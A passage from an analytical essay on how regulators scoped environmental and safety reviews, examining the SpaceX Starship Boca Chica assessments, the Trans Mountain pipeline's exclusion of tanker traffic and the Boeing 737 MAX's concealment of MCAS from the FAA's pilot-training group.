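Public comment arguably worked as intended. People objected to industrial plants in a sensitive place, and SpaceX dropped them. The FAA reported lower air emissions in the final assessment than in the draft, partly for this reason. The technical explanations are plausible, and the launch site has operated without at least the desalination plant, since trucks were still bringing water in April 2025. If SpaceX dropped the plants because it no longer needed them, it did not split its project.

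The other argument is that the withdrawal helped SpaceX avoid a full impact statement. The FAA had considered preparing one, and two wildlife agencies had recommended it. The project was close enough to the threshold that the FAA needed mitigation in three categories to keep it below. The desalination plant, gas works and power plant would probably have worsened at least the visual effects. They had also given objectors one of their clearest arguments for a full review, and withdrawing them removed that argument.

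However, the FAA chose the shorter form of assessment in 2021, when all four plants were still in the project, so that choice did not depend on their withdrawal. The agency could still have changed its decision after the comments. Neither the FAA's stated reasons nor the court ruling shows that SpaceX withdrew the plants to avoid an impact statement. The critics have a better case about the components that SpaceX left undecided or added later.

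### The launch-pad water

The final assessment removed the desalination plant but left open whether SpaceX would build the deluge system the plant was meant to supply. Such a system cools the pad and reduces noise, and some commenters had suggested it to make launches quieter. In June 2022 SpaceX was "still considering" it.

In April 2023 the FAA gave notice of a written re-evaluation covering ocean landings and water for a "detonation suppression system" at the pad. In a written re-evaluation, the agency checks whether an earlier assessment is still valid or a new or supplementary one is needed.

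The first launch of the full rocket was the same month. It destroyed the launch pad and threw pieces of concrete six miles (10 kilometres), according to a news report, *US judge rejects lawsuit challenge to SpaceX launch site*. The rocket exploded shortly after take-off, and debris fell on nearby animal habitats, according to The Texas Tribune's *Judge dismisses environmental lawsuit against FAA over failed SpaceX launch* (2025).

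SpaceX then installed a water-cooled steel plate under the rocket. In November 2023 the FAA completed another re-evaluation, which covered how this deluge system would operate. A further re-evaluation in October 2024 covered the system's use when the first stage returned to the launch site to land.

The water also needed a discharge permit because it could carry pollutants off the site. SpaceX first got coverage under a general Texas permit for industrial sites. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the Texas environmental regulator later found that the deluge system needed an individual permit, which the Texas regulator issued on 18 February 2025. This permit came 15 months after the November re-evaluation, and SpaceX had already launched four times in 2024 alone.

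The FAA could have assessed the deluge system in 2022 by assuming that SpaceX would build it, and to some extent it did. The FAA's *Executive Summary of the Final Tiered Environmental Assessment for SpaceX Starship/Super Heavy* (2025) says that the agency had evaluated the discharges in the 2022 assessment and in November 2023. But SpaceX had not committed to the system, and the final 2022 assessment did not settle whether launches would go ahead without it. Comparing launches with and without the water would have required predicting what the exhaust would do to an unprotected pad.

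Still, a fuller assessment might not have prevented the damage. SpaceX misjudged the risk even though it had an obvious interest in keeping its launch pad intact.

### From five launches a year to 25

The 2022 assessment covered up to five launches a year of the full rocket, plus five suborbital launches of the upper stage alone. Some commenters had predicted that SpaceX would want more. The FAA replied that the number of launches, the landing sites and the vehicle might change during the five-year licence, and that it would assess any changes when SpaceX proposed them.

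The changes soon followed. Besides the re-evaluations, the FAA published a tiered assessment of Indian Ocean landings in March 2024. In April 2025 it completed another tiered assessment, which allowed up to 25 launches and 25 landings of each stage a year. The rocket had also grown, and the table compares the two sets of plans using FAA figures.

| | 2022 assessment | 2025 assessment |
|---|---|---|
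| Launches of the full rocket per year | 5 | 25 |
| Upper-stage landings per year | 10 | 25 |
| First-stage landings per year | 5 | 25 |
| First-stage thrust (meganewtons) | 74 | 103 |
| Water storage at the pad (gallons) | not decided | 422,000 |

The FAA again avoided a full impact statement by issuing a *Mitigated Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision*. In February 2026 it finished the *Final Tiered Environmental Assessment for Updates to Airspace Closures*, which covers additional launch trajectories and upper-stage landings at Boca Chica. That assessment also led to a *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision*, tiered from the 2022 assessment.

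Tiering has advantages here. SpaceX develops the rocket by flying it and changing the design, so a single assessment in 2022 would have required guesswork about much of what followed. The public also had a chance to respond to the larger launch programme, and the FAA received 112 comments on its first draft in 2024 and 12,303 on a revised one.

The 2022 assessment covered five full launches a year and did not address the later growth to 25, even in outline. SpaceX was developing a reusable rocket, and frequent flights are much of the reason for reusing one. Even without an exact forecast, the FAA could have estimated the effects at several launch rates, then authorised only the lowest until it knew more.

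In 2025 the FAA also relied on earlier documents for subjects it said had not changed, including access restrictions and "anomalies", its term for explosions and other failures. By then SpaceX had launched the full rocket eight times, so the FAA had evidence about failures that was not available in 2022.

The FAA's decision on the same rocket at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida followed a full environmental impact statement, according to the agency's *Record of Decision for SpaceX Starship-Super Heavy Launch Vehicle*. A full review of Starship was therefore feasible, but the law did not necessarily require one at Boca Chica, because the sites and the proposed operations differ.

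Another part of the expansion depends on the Fish and Wildlife Service, which plans to trade SpaceX more than 700 acres of refuge land for about 683 acres elsewhere. Conservation groups and a Native American tribe sued, but FOX 26 Houston's *Federal court allows SpaceX and Federal Government to proceed* (2026) reports that on 22 September a judge refused to halt the exchange while the case continues.

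### The court's ruling on the 2022 assessment

The Center for Biological Diversity and other groups challenged the 2022 assessment in May 2023, arguing that the FAA should have prepared a full impact statement. Nichols ruled for the FAA and SpaceX on 15 September 2025. He applied the deference the Supreme Court had required in Seven County four months earlier and held that it also covers an agency's decision not to prepare an impact statement.

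He compared the licence with what would happen if the FAA refused it. SpaceX would keep its site, go on building rockets there and continue tests that did not involve a launch. The FAA therefore had to consider only the added effects of the launches and the construction supporting them. This is the normal way to measure a decision's effect, but it narrows each later assessment, because whatever the company has already built becomes part of the starting point.

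The wildlife agencies' early calls for a full review did not bind the FAA either. Nichols found that the FAA had taken their concerns seriously and developed mitigation in response. Both agencies later accepted the FAA's conclusions or at least did not object to them.

The challengers concentrated on lighting, noise, closures and explosions. Nichols found two possible flaws in the FAA's analysis of explosions. It assumed, with little explanation, that 10 per cent of ground engine tests would fail, and it did not explicitly estimate how many launches would fail. SpaceX's methods for restoring the algal flats where shorebirds feed were also unproven. Nichols upheld the assessment mainly because SpaceX had agreed with the Texas wildlife department to monitor the flats, try different methods and provide other compensation if restoration failed.

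The challengers also doubted SpaceX's estimate of closures, because earlier estimates had been too low. The licences based on the 2014 statement allowed 180 hours a year, but the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded more than 1,000 in 2019. (The FAA says most closures up to 2022 were for tests it does not license.) Nichols replied that the new limits, 500 hours for planned operations and 300 for responses to failures, were conditions of the licence. If SpaceX substantially exceeded them, the FAA might have to assess the closures again.

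SpaceX had argued more broadly that the FAA did not need to carry out a full NEPA review, because the law on space launches does not let it refuse a licence on environmental grounds. This resembles Sotomayor's reasoning in Seven County. Nichols did not rule on SpaceX's argument because he found the assessment adequate. If SpaceX is right, including the four plants could have delayed the licence, but the FAA could not lawfully have refused it because of their environmental effects.

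The ruling does not discuss the withdrawn plants. It also does not decide the challengers' claims about what the FAA did after the 2022 assessment. The Climate Litigation Database entry for *Center for Biological Diversity v. Federal Aviation Administration* listed no appeal as of May 2026.

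## Trans Mountain pipeline: the tanker traffic defined out of the project

The Trans Mountain pipeline carries oil about 1,147 kilometres, from Edmonton, Alberta, to the Pacific coast near Vancouver. In December 2013 its operator, then part of the energy company Kinder Morgan, applied to build a second line and raise capacity from 300,000 to 890,000 barrels a day. The plan included three new berths at the Westridge tanker terminal in Burnaby, next to Vancouver. About 34 tankers a month would load there instead of about five, and up to 71 per cent of the oil could leave by sea, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's judgment in *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada* (Dawson, 2018).

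The main approval was a federal certificate. The National Energy Board, which regulated pipelines, assessed the application and advised the federal cabinet, which made the decision. The Board defined the project as ending at the terminal, which excluded the tankers. The cabinet approved the project in November 2016, and the court quashed the approval in August 2018. The Board then repeated the assessment with the tankers included, and the cabinet approved the project again in June 2019. Assessments of the same project with and without the disputed component can therefore be compared.

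### Where the Board ended the project

Canada's 2012 environmental assessment law applied to a "designated project". For a long pipeline, this meant the pipeline itself and "any physical activity that is incidental" to it. The law did not define "incidental", so somebody had to decide whether the tanker traffic was incidental to the pipeline.

The National Energy Board decided in April 2014 that the project did not include the tanker traffic, and gave no reasons. It said it would consider the tankers under the National Energy Board Act, which it used to judge whether a pipeline was in the public interest. The environmental assessment would cover them only where their effects combined with those of the pipeline and terminal.

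The Board came closest to explaining why it left out the tanker traffic in its May 2016 report. It wrote that it had no authority over ships, which Transport Canada, the Coast Guard, the port and the pilotage authority already regulated in detail. It could set conditions for the pipeline from Edmonton to the terminal, but not beyond.

This is a reasonable concern. A pipeline regulator cannot order ships to slow down or move a shipping lane, and neither could Trans Mountain, which did not own the tankers. The Board had also raised the subject openly in 2013, when it put shipping on its list of issues and told the company to submit information on routes, speeds and credible worst-case oil spills.

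The Board could have included the tankers from the start. Trans Mountain's *Application Summary Volume 8 Marine Transportation* describes a study area that ran from the terminal to the 12-nautical-mile limit of Canada's territorial sea. The Board chose the same limit in 2018 when it included the tankers in the project. The information was therefore available, unlike at Sizewell C, where the courts accepted a deferral partly because nobody had chosen a water source.

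No document shows that the Board excluded the tankers to protect the approval. But the exclusion made a favourable conclusion possible, because the Board found serious harm from the tankers.

### Significant harm, but not from "the project"

The tankers' route crosses the Salish Sea, the inland waters around Vancouver Island and Washington State. It passes through habitat critical to the endangered southern resident killer whales. Ship noise disturbs the whales and may be one reason they are not recovering.

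The Board devoted a chapter of its report to the tankers. It found that the whale population was already in such poor condition that any further harm would be significant. The project's tankers would make up at most 13.9 per cent of ship traffic in most of the study area, and that share would fall as other traffic grew. Even so, the Board concluded that the tankers were likely to cause significant harm to the whales and to Indigenous cultural practices connected with them. It considered a large oil spill or a collision with a whale unlikely, but thought a spill could be catastrophic for any whale exposed to it.

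The Board then looked for ways to reduce the harm. Trans Mountain said the only known ways to reduce the risk of collisions were to move the shipping lanes or slow the ships down, and both were up to Transport Canada. Transport Canada replied that it was not considering either measure to protect marine mammals in British Columbia. The Board encouraged other authorities to look into such measures and required the company to draw up a programme to protect marine mammals, but acknowledged that the programme might not produce anything effective.

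In its 2016 report, *Trans Mountain Expansion Project*, the National Energy Board studied the tankers and found significant harm. It described part of this work as an environmental assessment under the National Energy Board Act. But it formally concluded under the environmental assessment law that the project was not likely to cause significant harm. The two findings were compatible because the tankers were not part of "the project".

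The definition also affected three legal duties:

- For everything inside the project, the Board had to consider accidents, cumulative effects, feasible ways to reduce harm, and alternatives such as other shipping routes. It did much of this for the tankers anyway, but only as far as it thought appropriate.
- If a project was likely to cause significant harm, the cabinet had to decide whether that harm could be "justified in the circumstances". With the tankers outside the project, the cabinet never had to answer this question about the whales.
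- Under section 79 of the Species at Risk Act, the Board had to notify the responsible ministers of likely effects on a protected species and identify those effects. If the project went ahead, it also had to ensure that somebody took measures to reduce and monitor them. The Board did notify the ministers about the whales, but held that section 79 did not apply to the tankers.

The third duty probably mattered most. Without it, the Board could recommend approval even though nobody had committed to a measure to protect the whales from the extra ships.

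The exclusion had less effect on the separate judgment about the public interest. The National Energy Board's *Summary of Recommendation on the Trans Mountain Pipeline Expansion Project* (2016) lists benefits and burdens for both the project and its shipping. The Board counted access to more markets as a considerable benefit but also weighed harm from the ships that would provide this access, whereas the council in the Ashchurch bridge case had counted only the benefits.

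### Why the court quashed the approval

First Nations, the cities of Vancouver and Burnaby, and two environmental groups went to court. One of them was the Tsleil-Waututh Nation, whose main community lies about three kilometres across the water from the terminal. It had already challenged the Board's definition in an appeal. The court dismissed that appeal in September 2016 but left the Tsleil-Waututh free to raise the point again, so when the cabinet approved the project two months later, it knew that a court might reject the definition.

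Dawson, with two other judges agreeing, quashed the approval on 30 August 2018 for two separate reasons.

The first was the scope of the assessment. The law did not limit incidental activities to those the Board regulated, and Dawson held that the Board could not add such a limit. The Board had also ignored federal guidance on what counts as incidental. One criterion is whether the company can "direct or influence" the activity. Trans Mountain did not own the tankers, but it could refuse to load any that did not meet its standards. The Board had itself relied on this power when it required the company to make tug escorts part of those standards.

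The government and the company replied that the definition had made no practical difference because the Board had studied the tankers anyway. Dawson accepted part of this argument, finding that the report had given the cabinet enough information about the harm to the whales and that the cabinet had understood it. But she held that the report was still inadequate. Its central conclusion, that the project was unlikely to cause significant harm, depended on leaving out the tankers. It also did not set out all the feasible measures to protect the whales. The Board could not regulate ships, but the federal government could, and the cabinet needed a full list of those measures before it decided.

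The government also pointed to its plans for protecting the whales and the oceans. Dawson welcomed these plans but called them "inchoate" (not yet developed) and held that they could not make up for the report's faults.

She sent the question of whether the tankers were incidental to the pipeline back to the Board to decide "on a principled basis".

The second reason was that the government had not met its duty to consult Indigenous peoples whose rights the project might affect. Dawson found that officials had acted in good faith and recorded the concerns carefully. But in the last stage of consultation, in 2016, they mostly took notes and seldom gave a real answer. They were unwilling to question the Board's findings, and they wrongly believed that the cabinet could not add conditions of its own. The government would have had to repeat that stage even if the Board had included the tankers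 in the project from the beginning.

The court rejected the regulator's lack of authority over tanker traffic as a reason to leave it out of the project's scope. The US Supreme Court later accepted a similar reason in Seven County, but the Canadian law, unlike the US one, expressly covered incidental activities. The Canadian decision was also made by a cabinet that could regulate the ships, whereas the US railway board that made the decision had no power over the drilling.

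### The second assessment

On 20 September 2018 the cabinet sent the report back and gave the Board 155 days. The Board asked for comments on whether to include the tankers, and then on how far from the coast to include them, 12 or 200 nautical miles. On 12 October it included them up to the 12-mile limit. Another federal panel treated shipping up to that limit as incidental when it assessed a container terminal at Roberts Bank, south of Vancouver, according to the Federal Review Panel's report.

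The hearing had 118 participants who could submit and question evidence, including 52 Indigenous participants and eight federal departments. Trans Mountain's *Federal Authorities File Direct Evidence for NEB Reconsideration Hearing* records that federal authorities submitted evidence on ways to reduce the harm, alternatives and follow-up monitoring. The Board delivered its new report on 22 February 2019, the last of the 155 days.

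The table compares the two assessments.

| | 2016: tankers outside the project | 2019: tankers inside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Tankers' effect on the whales | Significant harm likely | Significant harm likely |
| Finding on the project as a whole | Significant harm unlikely | Significant harm likely |
| Conditions | 157 | 156 |
| Measures outside the Board's authority | Encouraged other regulators to explore them | 16 recommendations to the cabinet |
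| Length of the Board's review | About two years, for everything | 155 days, mainly for shipping |
| Board's advice | Approve | Approve |
| Cabinet's decision | Approved | Approved, with the harm declared justified |

The National Energy Board's finding of harm to the whales did not change, but this time the Board attributed that harm to the project, so it could no longer conclude that the project was unlikely to cause significant harm. Its *Introduction and Disposition (an excerpt from the Reconsideration Report)* also describes the tankers' greenhouse gas emissions as likely to be significant. The Board advised the cabinet that the project's benefits, including jobs, tax revenue and access to more markets, could justify the harm.

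The conditions on the company changed little. The National Energy Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the Board turned one condition into a recommendation and revised six others, although its list notes no change to one of the six. The revised conditions require, for example, a response to any oil spill within two hours in Vancouver's harbour and within six hours on the rest of the route. During the first review, Trans Mountain had already offered to exceed the legal standard for spill response.

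The recommendations to the government were the main addition. According to the National Energy Board's *Conditions and Recommendations Overview*, the Board asked the cabinet to:

- offset the extra noise and collision risk from the tankers on each part of the route
- make strong tug escorts compulsory for the project's tankers
- prepare a plan for managing cumulative effects across the Salish Sea
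- consider slowing ships down, limiting whale-watching boats and making ferries quieter.

The Board had a practical reason for the first of these. The tankers would be a small part of the traffic, so measures that applied to all ships could reduce the noise by more than the tankers added. But the tankers would add noise as soon as they sailed, while the offsets depended on later government action. The Board asked the government only to consider slowdowns and report on whether they would work. None of the 16 recommendations would limit the number of tankers.

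On 18 June 2019 the cabinet approved the project again. In its order (Canada Gazette, 2019), it acknowledged that significant harm is likely, declared that the harm can be justified and promised to carry out all 16 recommendations. It also amended six conditions in response to Indigenous groups, so those changes came from the new consultation, not the wider assessment.

### What including the tankers changed

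The cabinet approved the project both with and without the tankers in the assessment, because it judged that the benefits outweighed the harm. In the worked example of project splitting, by contrast, leaving out a harmful component turned a refusal into an approval. The cabinet also already knew about the harm to the whales in 2016, before the second report.

The cabinet had to say and promise more in 2019 than in 2016. In 2016 it could approve the project on the basis that it was unlikely to cause significant harm. In 2019 it had to admit that significant harm was likely, justify it, and respond to a list of recommended measures within the cabinet's own power. The Board said it drew on the court's judgment when it wrote these recommendations, so they are the clearest result of including the tankers.

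It is harder to say how much the whales gained, because the government was already working on the problem. The National Energy Board's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2017), signed before the judgment, records an agreement between the Board and federal ministers to support the whales' recovery through the project's conditions. New scientific studies had appeared since the first hearing. During the repeated consultation, the government also offered some measures, including an initiative for quieter ships. Some of the protection might have come without the wider assessment.

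The project's ownership also weakens the comparison. When the cabinet made its decision in June 2019, the federal government owned the pipeline. A cabinet without that financial interest might have weighed the same findings differently, although the 2016 cabinet approved the project when Kinder Morgan still owned it.

### What the exclusion cost

The judgment voided the certificate. Major construction had just started but soon stopped, and thousands of people lost their jobs, according to SaskToday's *National Energy Board Again Recommends Trans Mountain Expansion*. More than nine months passed before the second approval.

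The exclusion caused only part of that delay. The Board finished its new assessment in February, and the cabinet normally had three months to decide after that, but it extended the deadline to 18 June to finish consulting Indigenous groups. The earlier consultation had also been inadequate, so the project would probably have lost its approval in 2018 even if the assessment had included the tankers.

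The company did not have to start over. The National Energy Board's *Project Background* says the Board's earlier decisions and orders remained valid unless the relevant circumstances had materially changed.

Kinder Morgan also escaped most of the consequences. Stikeman Elliott's *A Steady Judicial Tune Resonates Uncertainty* reports that the company's shareholders voted to sell the project to the federal government later on the day the court released its judgment. The government therefore bore the cost of a delay that its own regulator and consultation had caused.

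Including the tankers in 2014 would probably have taken much less work than assessing them later. The Board already had the company's study of the route and later collected evidence about the whales, spills and other ships. It would still have needed to examine what the federal government could do about the traffic, and the government would have had to acknowledge significant harm when approving the project. But the 2019 decision suggests that the project could still have been approved.

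## Boeing 737 MAX: the flight-control function left out of the pilot-training review

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner, the fourth generation of a design from the 1960s. Two crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

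Boeing told the FAA officials who certified the aircraft that MCAS could operate at low speed, but it did not tell the separate group that set the pilots' training. In 2021 it admitted that two employees had withheld this information to protect a decision that pilots would not need simulator training. The function was left out because Boeing withheld the information from one of several reviewers. The evidence of motive is much stronger here than for Sizewell C, Starship or Trans Mountain.

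### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it fitted larger engines to the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing needed only an amended certificate, which the FAA grants for a new version of an approved aircraft.

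One group of FAA officials decided whether the MAX met the safety standards, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots of the previous 737 would need. US airlines could not fly the MAX until both groups had decided. The groups had different staff and managers, according to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing.

The training group uses five training levels, from A (least demanding) to E. Pilots could complete Level B training in a few hours on a computer or tablet. Level D generally meant training in a full-flight simulator, so an airline would have to buy or rent a machine costing millions of dollars, bring its pilots to it and do without them while they trained.

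Boeing therefore made Level B a design objective. An airline that already flew the 737 could then switch to the MAX cheaply, which gave it a reason not to buy from Airbus. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines, one of its largest 737 customers, $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Boeing later put the cost of introducing that training at $243.6 million, and prosecutors used that figure as the company's gain from the offence.

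In December 2014 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX wrote to a colleague that he would be blamed if the company lost Level B, and that people would say he had cost Boeing "tens of millions of dollars". His team was responsible for giving the training group the information it needed.

### What MCAS did

The new engines were too big for the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a tight turn at high speed, the nose tended to rise further and the pilot felt less resistance in the control column. Airliners almost never make such a turn in service, but the FAA requires the aircraft to handle it smoothly. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When these did not solve the problem, it added MCAS, which lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal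 stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS originally activated only when it detected two signs of such a turn, a high angle of attack and a high g-force. It operated when the aircraft was flying at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound, and it moved the stabiliser by up to about 0.6 degrees.

In March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign of MCAS, because the aircraft also needed help to meet the FAA's rules on handling near a stall at low speed. The minimum speed at which it could activate fell to about 0.2 times the speed of sound, so it could operate soon after take-off. The air exerts less force on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser had to move further for the same effect, up to about 2.5 degrees per activation. Boeing also removed the g-force condition, since an aircraft can stall at low speed without a high g-force.

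The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. With the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, a failed sensor could therefore start this sequence:

1. The sensor reports a dangerously high angle although the aircraft is flying normally.
2. MCAS tilts the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds, and the nose drops.
3. A pilot presses the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which interrupts MCAS and brings the nose back up.
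4. If the sensor still reports a high angle, MCAS starts again five seconds after the pilot releases the switches.

The pilots could end the sequence by disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches, but they first had to recognise what was moving the stabiliser. Boeing had designed an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft it did not work.

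Boeing staff had noticed parts of the problem. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, an engineer asked whether MCAS's repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, although he saw that a pilot countering MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

### Which group knew what

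| Group | Its task | What it knew about MCAS at low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's programme leaders | Approve the design | They approved the change in March 2016. The chief project engineer did not know that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. |
| FAA certification staff | Decide whether the aircraft met safety standards | Boeing told them about the wider speed range, but gave them incomplete and scattered information about MCAS. |
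| Boeing's technical pilots | Inform the FAA's training group | They discovered it in November 2016. |
| FAA Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set pilot training | It found out after the first crash. |
| Airline pilots | Fly the aircraft | Their manuals and training materials did not cover MCAS. |

Boeing's safety assessment should have brought the technical information together, but FAA staff concluded in a draft review after the first crash that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from it. The House committee found that after the redesign Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed.

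In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result with the FAA, and the committee acknowledged that the company was not required to.

In June 2019 the FAA set up an expert panel with NASA and foreign aviation authorities. The panel's findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). In passages that the House committee quotes, the panel found that the FAA knew about MCAS, but that Boeing had given the information piecemeal to groups that were not in contact with each other. The certification documents did not make FAA specialists aware of key details such as the sensor inputs and the limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

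The panel believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have required a special paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column. So incomplete information may have weakened the safety review as well as the training review.

The panel's finding doesn't contradict Boeing's claim that it told certification staff about the low-speed change. An engineer can know that a system operates over a wider range of speeds without knowing that it depends on one sensor. Boeing's chief project engineer had approved the redesign without knowing about the reliance on a single sensor.

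### How MCAS came to be left out of the manuals

In 2012, Boeing considered adding a warning light for MCAS failures, which would have made pilots aware that the system existed. It instead used the failure light for Speed Trim, an older system that also adjusts the stabiliser automatically.

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed whether to drop the name MCAS. They wrote in the company's tracking database, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". They decided to keep the name inside the company but to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. They noted in their minutes that calling it a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan.

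On 30 March 2016, hours after the programme leaders approved the redesign, the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He reasoned that pilots would never encounter it in normal flight. This had been true of the original design, on which he and his colleagues had briefed the training group in June 2015. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request, and the pilot's later messages suggest that he did not know about the redesign either.

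In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B, assuming that Boeing would make no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. On 10 November the chief technical pilot warned colleagues about a proposed change to another part of the flight controls. He wrote that telling the regulators about a new difference from the old 737 would be "a huge threat to that differences training determination".

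Five days later he was flying the MAX in a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. In a chat message, he told a colleague on his team that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. A senior engineer then confirmed that MCAS could activate outside high-speed turns.

The training group sent Boeing a draft of its report on 17 November. In Boeing's comments, the chief technical pilot asked the group to delete a reference to MCAS, saying that the system operated outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January 2017, again without mentioning the change. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March. On 5 July the training group published its report, which required only Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Boeing and the airlines based their manuals on the report.

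The training group could have assessed the low-speed function before the final report. Boeing had approved the function more than a year earlier, and its chief technical pilot had known about it for almost eight months. Boeing might have faced a delay or the cost of simulator training, but neither Boeing nor the group would have had to guess about a future design.

### How far the evidence of motive goes

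In a statement of facts that formed part of its 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that the two technical pilots had intentionally deceived the training group, at least in part to benefit the company. They withheld what they knew to avoid any step that might threaten Level B. This is an unusually direct admission that people concealed a component to protect an approval. However, Boeing made it to avoid a trial, so no court tested it against the evidence at the time.

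The Justice Department limited the blame to those two employees. It found that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. One reason for this finding was that other employees had told the FAA's certification staff about the low-speed change, which they would probably not have done if the company as a whole had wanted to hide it.

The House committee saw a broader effort that began with the 2013 plan. The meeting minutes show that employees wanted to avoid extra certification work and training. But the plan concerned how to describe MCAS, and no senior managers attended. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA such information, and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim.

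Even an accurate description can lead a reviewer to overlook a subject. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and that the FAA therefore did not examine it closely. The documents show a commercial motive for playing down MCAS from 2013 on, but the evidence of deliberate concealment from the training group starts in November 2016.

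The Joint Authorities panel found a weakness in the arrangement that had Boeing employees do certification work for the FAA. It reported "undue pressures" on those employees, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Senior managers could make the importance of Level B clear without ordering anyone to hide a fact, which would explain why investigators found strong evidence of pressure but charged only one employee.

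### Boeing's reasons and the pilot's acquittal

Boeing had a technical argument for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, told the House committee in 2019 that a manual should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, not every detail of its systems. Too much detail can hide the important parts. If MCAS failed, pilots would see the stabiliser moving when it should not, and they already had a procedure for that, which ended with the cut-out switches and applied whatever the cause.

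The flight before the first crash gives this argument some support. The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cut-out switches, and they landed safely.

The next day's crew did not have his help, and the previous captain had not recorded the use of the switches. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. Indonesian investigators concluded that pilots who did not know about MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster. The procedure could work, but Boeing had made it harder for pilots to recognise when they needed it.

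The argument also fits the original MCAS much better than the redesigned one. A manual can reasonably omit a function that operates only in extreme turns. Once MCAS could act shortly after take-off on the reading of one sensor, pilots were far more likely to encounter it. Muilenburg's explanation does not mention the concern about training costs in the 2013 minutes.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, that his chat message was about a malfunctioning simulator, and that the company and the government were using him as a scapegoat.

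He was tried for defrauding airlines, while Boeing had admitted conspiring to defraud the FAA's training group, so his acquittal does not directly contradict Boeing's admission. But prosecutors relied on much the same messages in both cases, and they failed to prove his intent beyond reasonable doubt. Boeing's admission is strong evidence against the company but much weaker evidence against him.

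### The crashes and the return to service

The first crash killed 189 people on 29 October 2018. In early November, Boeing and the FAA issued instructions to pilots that did not name MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information. The second crash killed 157 people four months later. Its crew used the cut-out switches but could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. When they later restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

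The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that honest disclosure would have led to training that prevented both crashes. The trial judge accepted a direct link between the deception and the deaths when he recognised the passengers and crew as victims of the crime. Simulator practice would probably have made a large difference. But the training group could have kept Level B and added only a written description of MCAS, and the second crash suggests that a description alone might not have been enough.

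The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, starting on 13 March 2019. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once each time they showed a high angle. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots could fly the aircraft again, which Boeing had worked for years to avoid.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. If an airliner has a system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command, the manufacturer must now tell the FAA how the system works and how it can fail, and the flight manual must describe it. The manual requirement directly addresses the omission of MCAS. The duty to inform the FAA might have helped less, since Boeing had told one group at the agency about the low-speed change and that group did not pass it on. The Act also requires the FAA to form a team from several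 disciplines when a manufacturer applies for a certificate for a new airliner, which could make this kind of gap less likely.

### How the criminal case ended

Under the January 2021 agreement, Boeing was to pay about $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to airlines for the grounding and $500 million to the victims' families. It also included a fine of $243.6 million, equal to the amount Boeing expected to save on simulator training. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the conspiracy charge after three years if the company kept to the terms.

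In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. That May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

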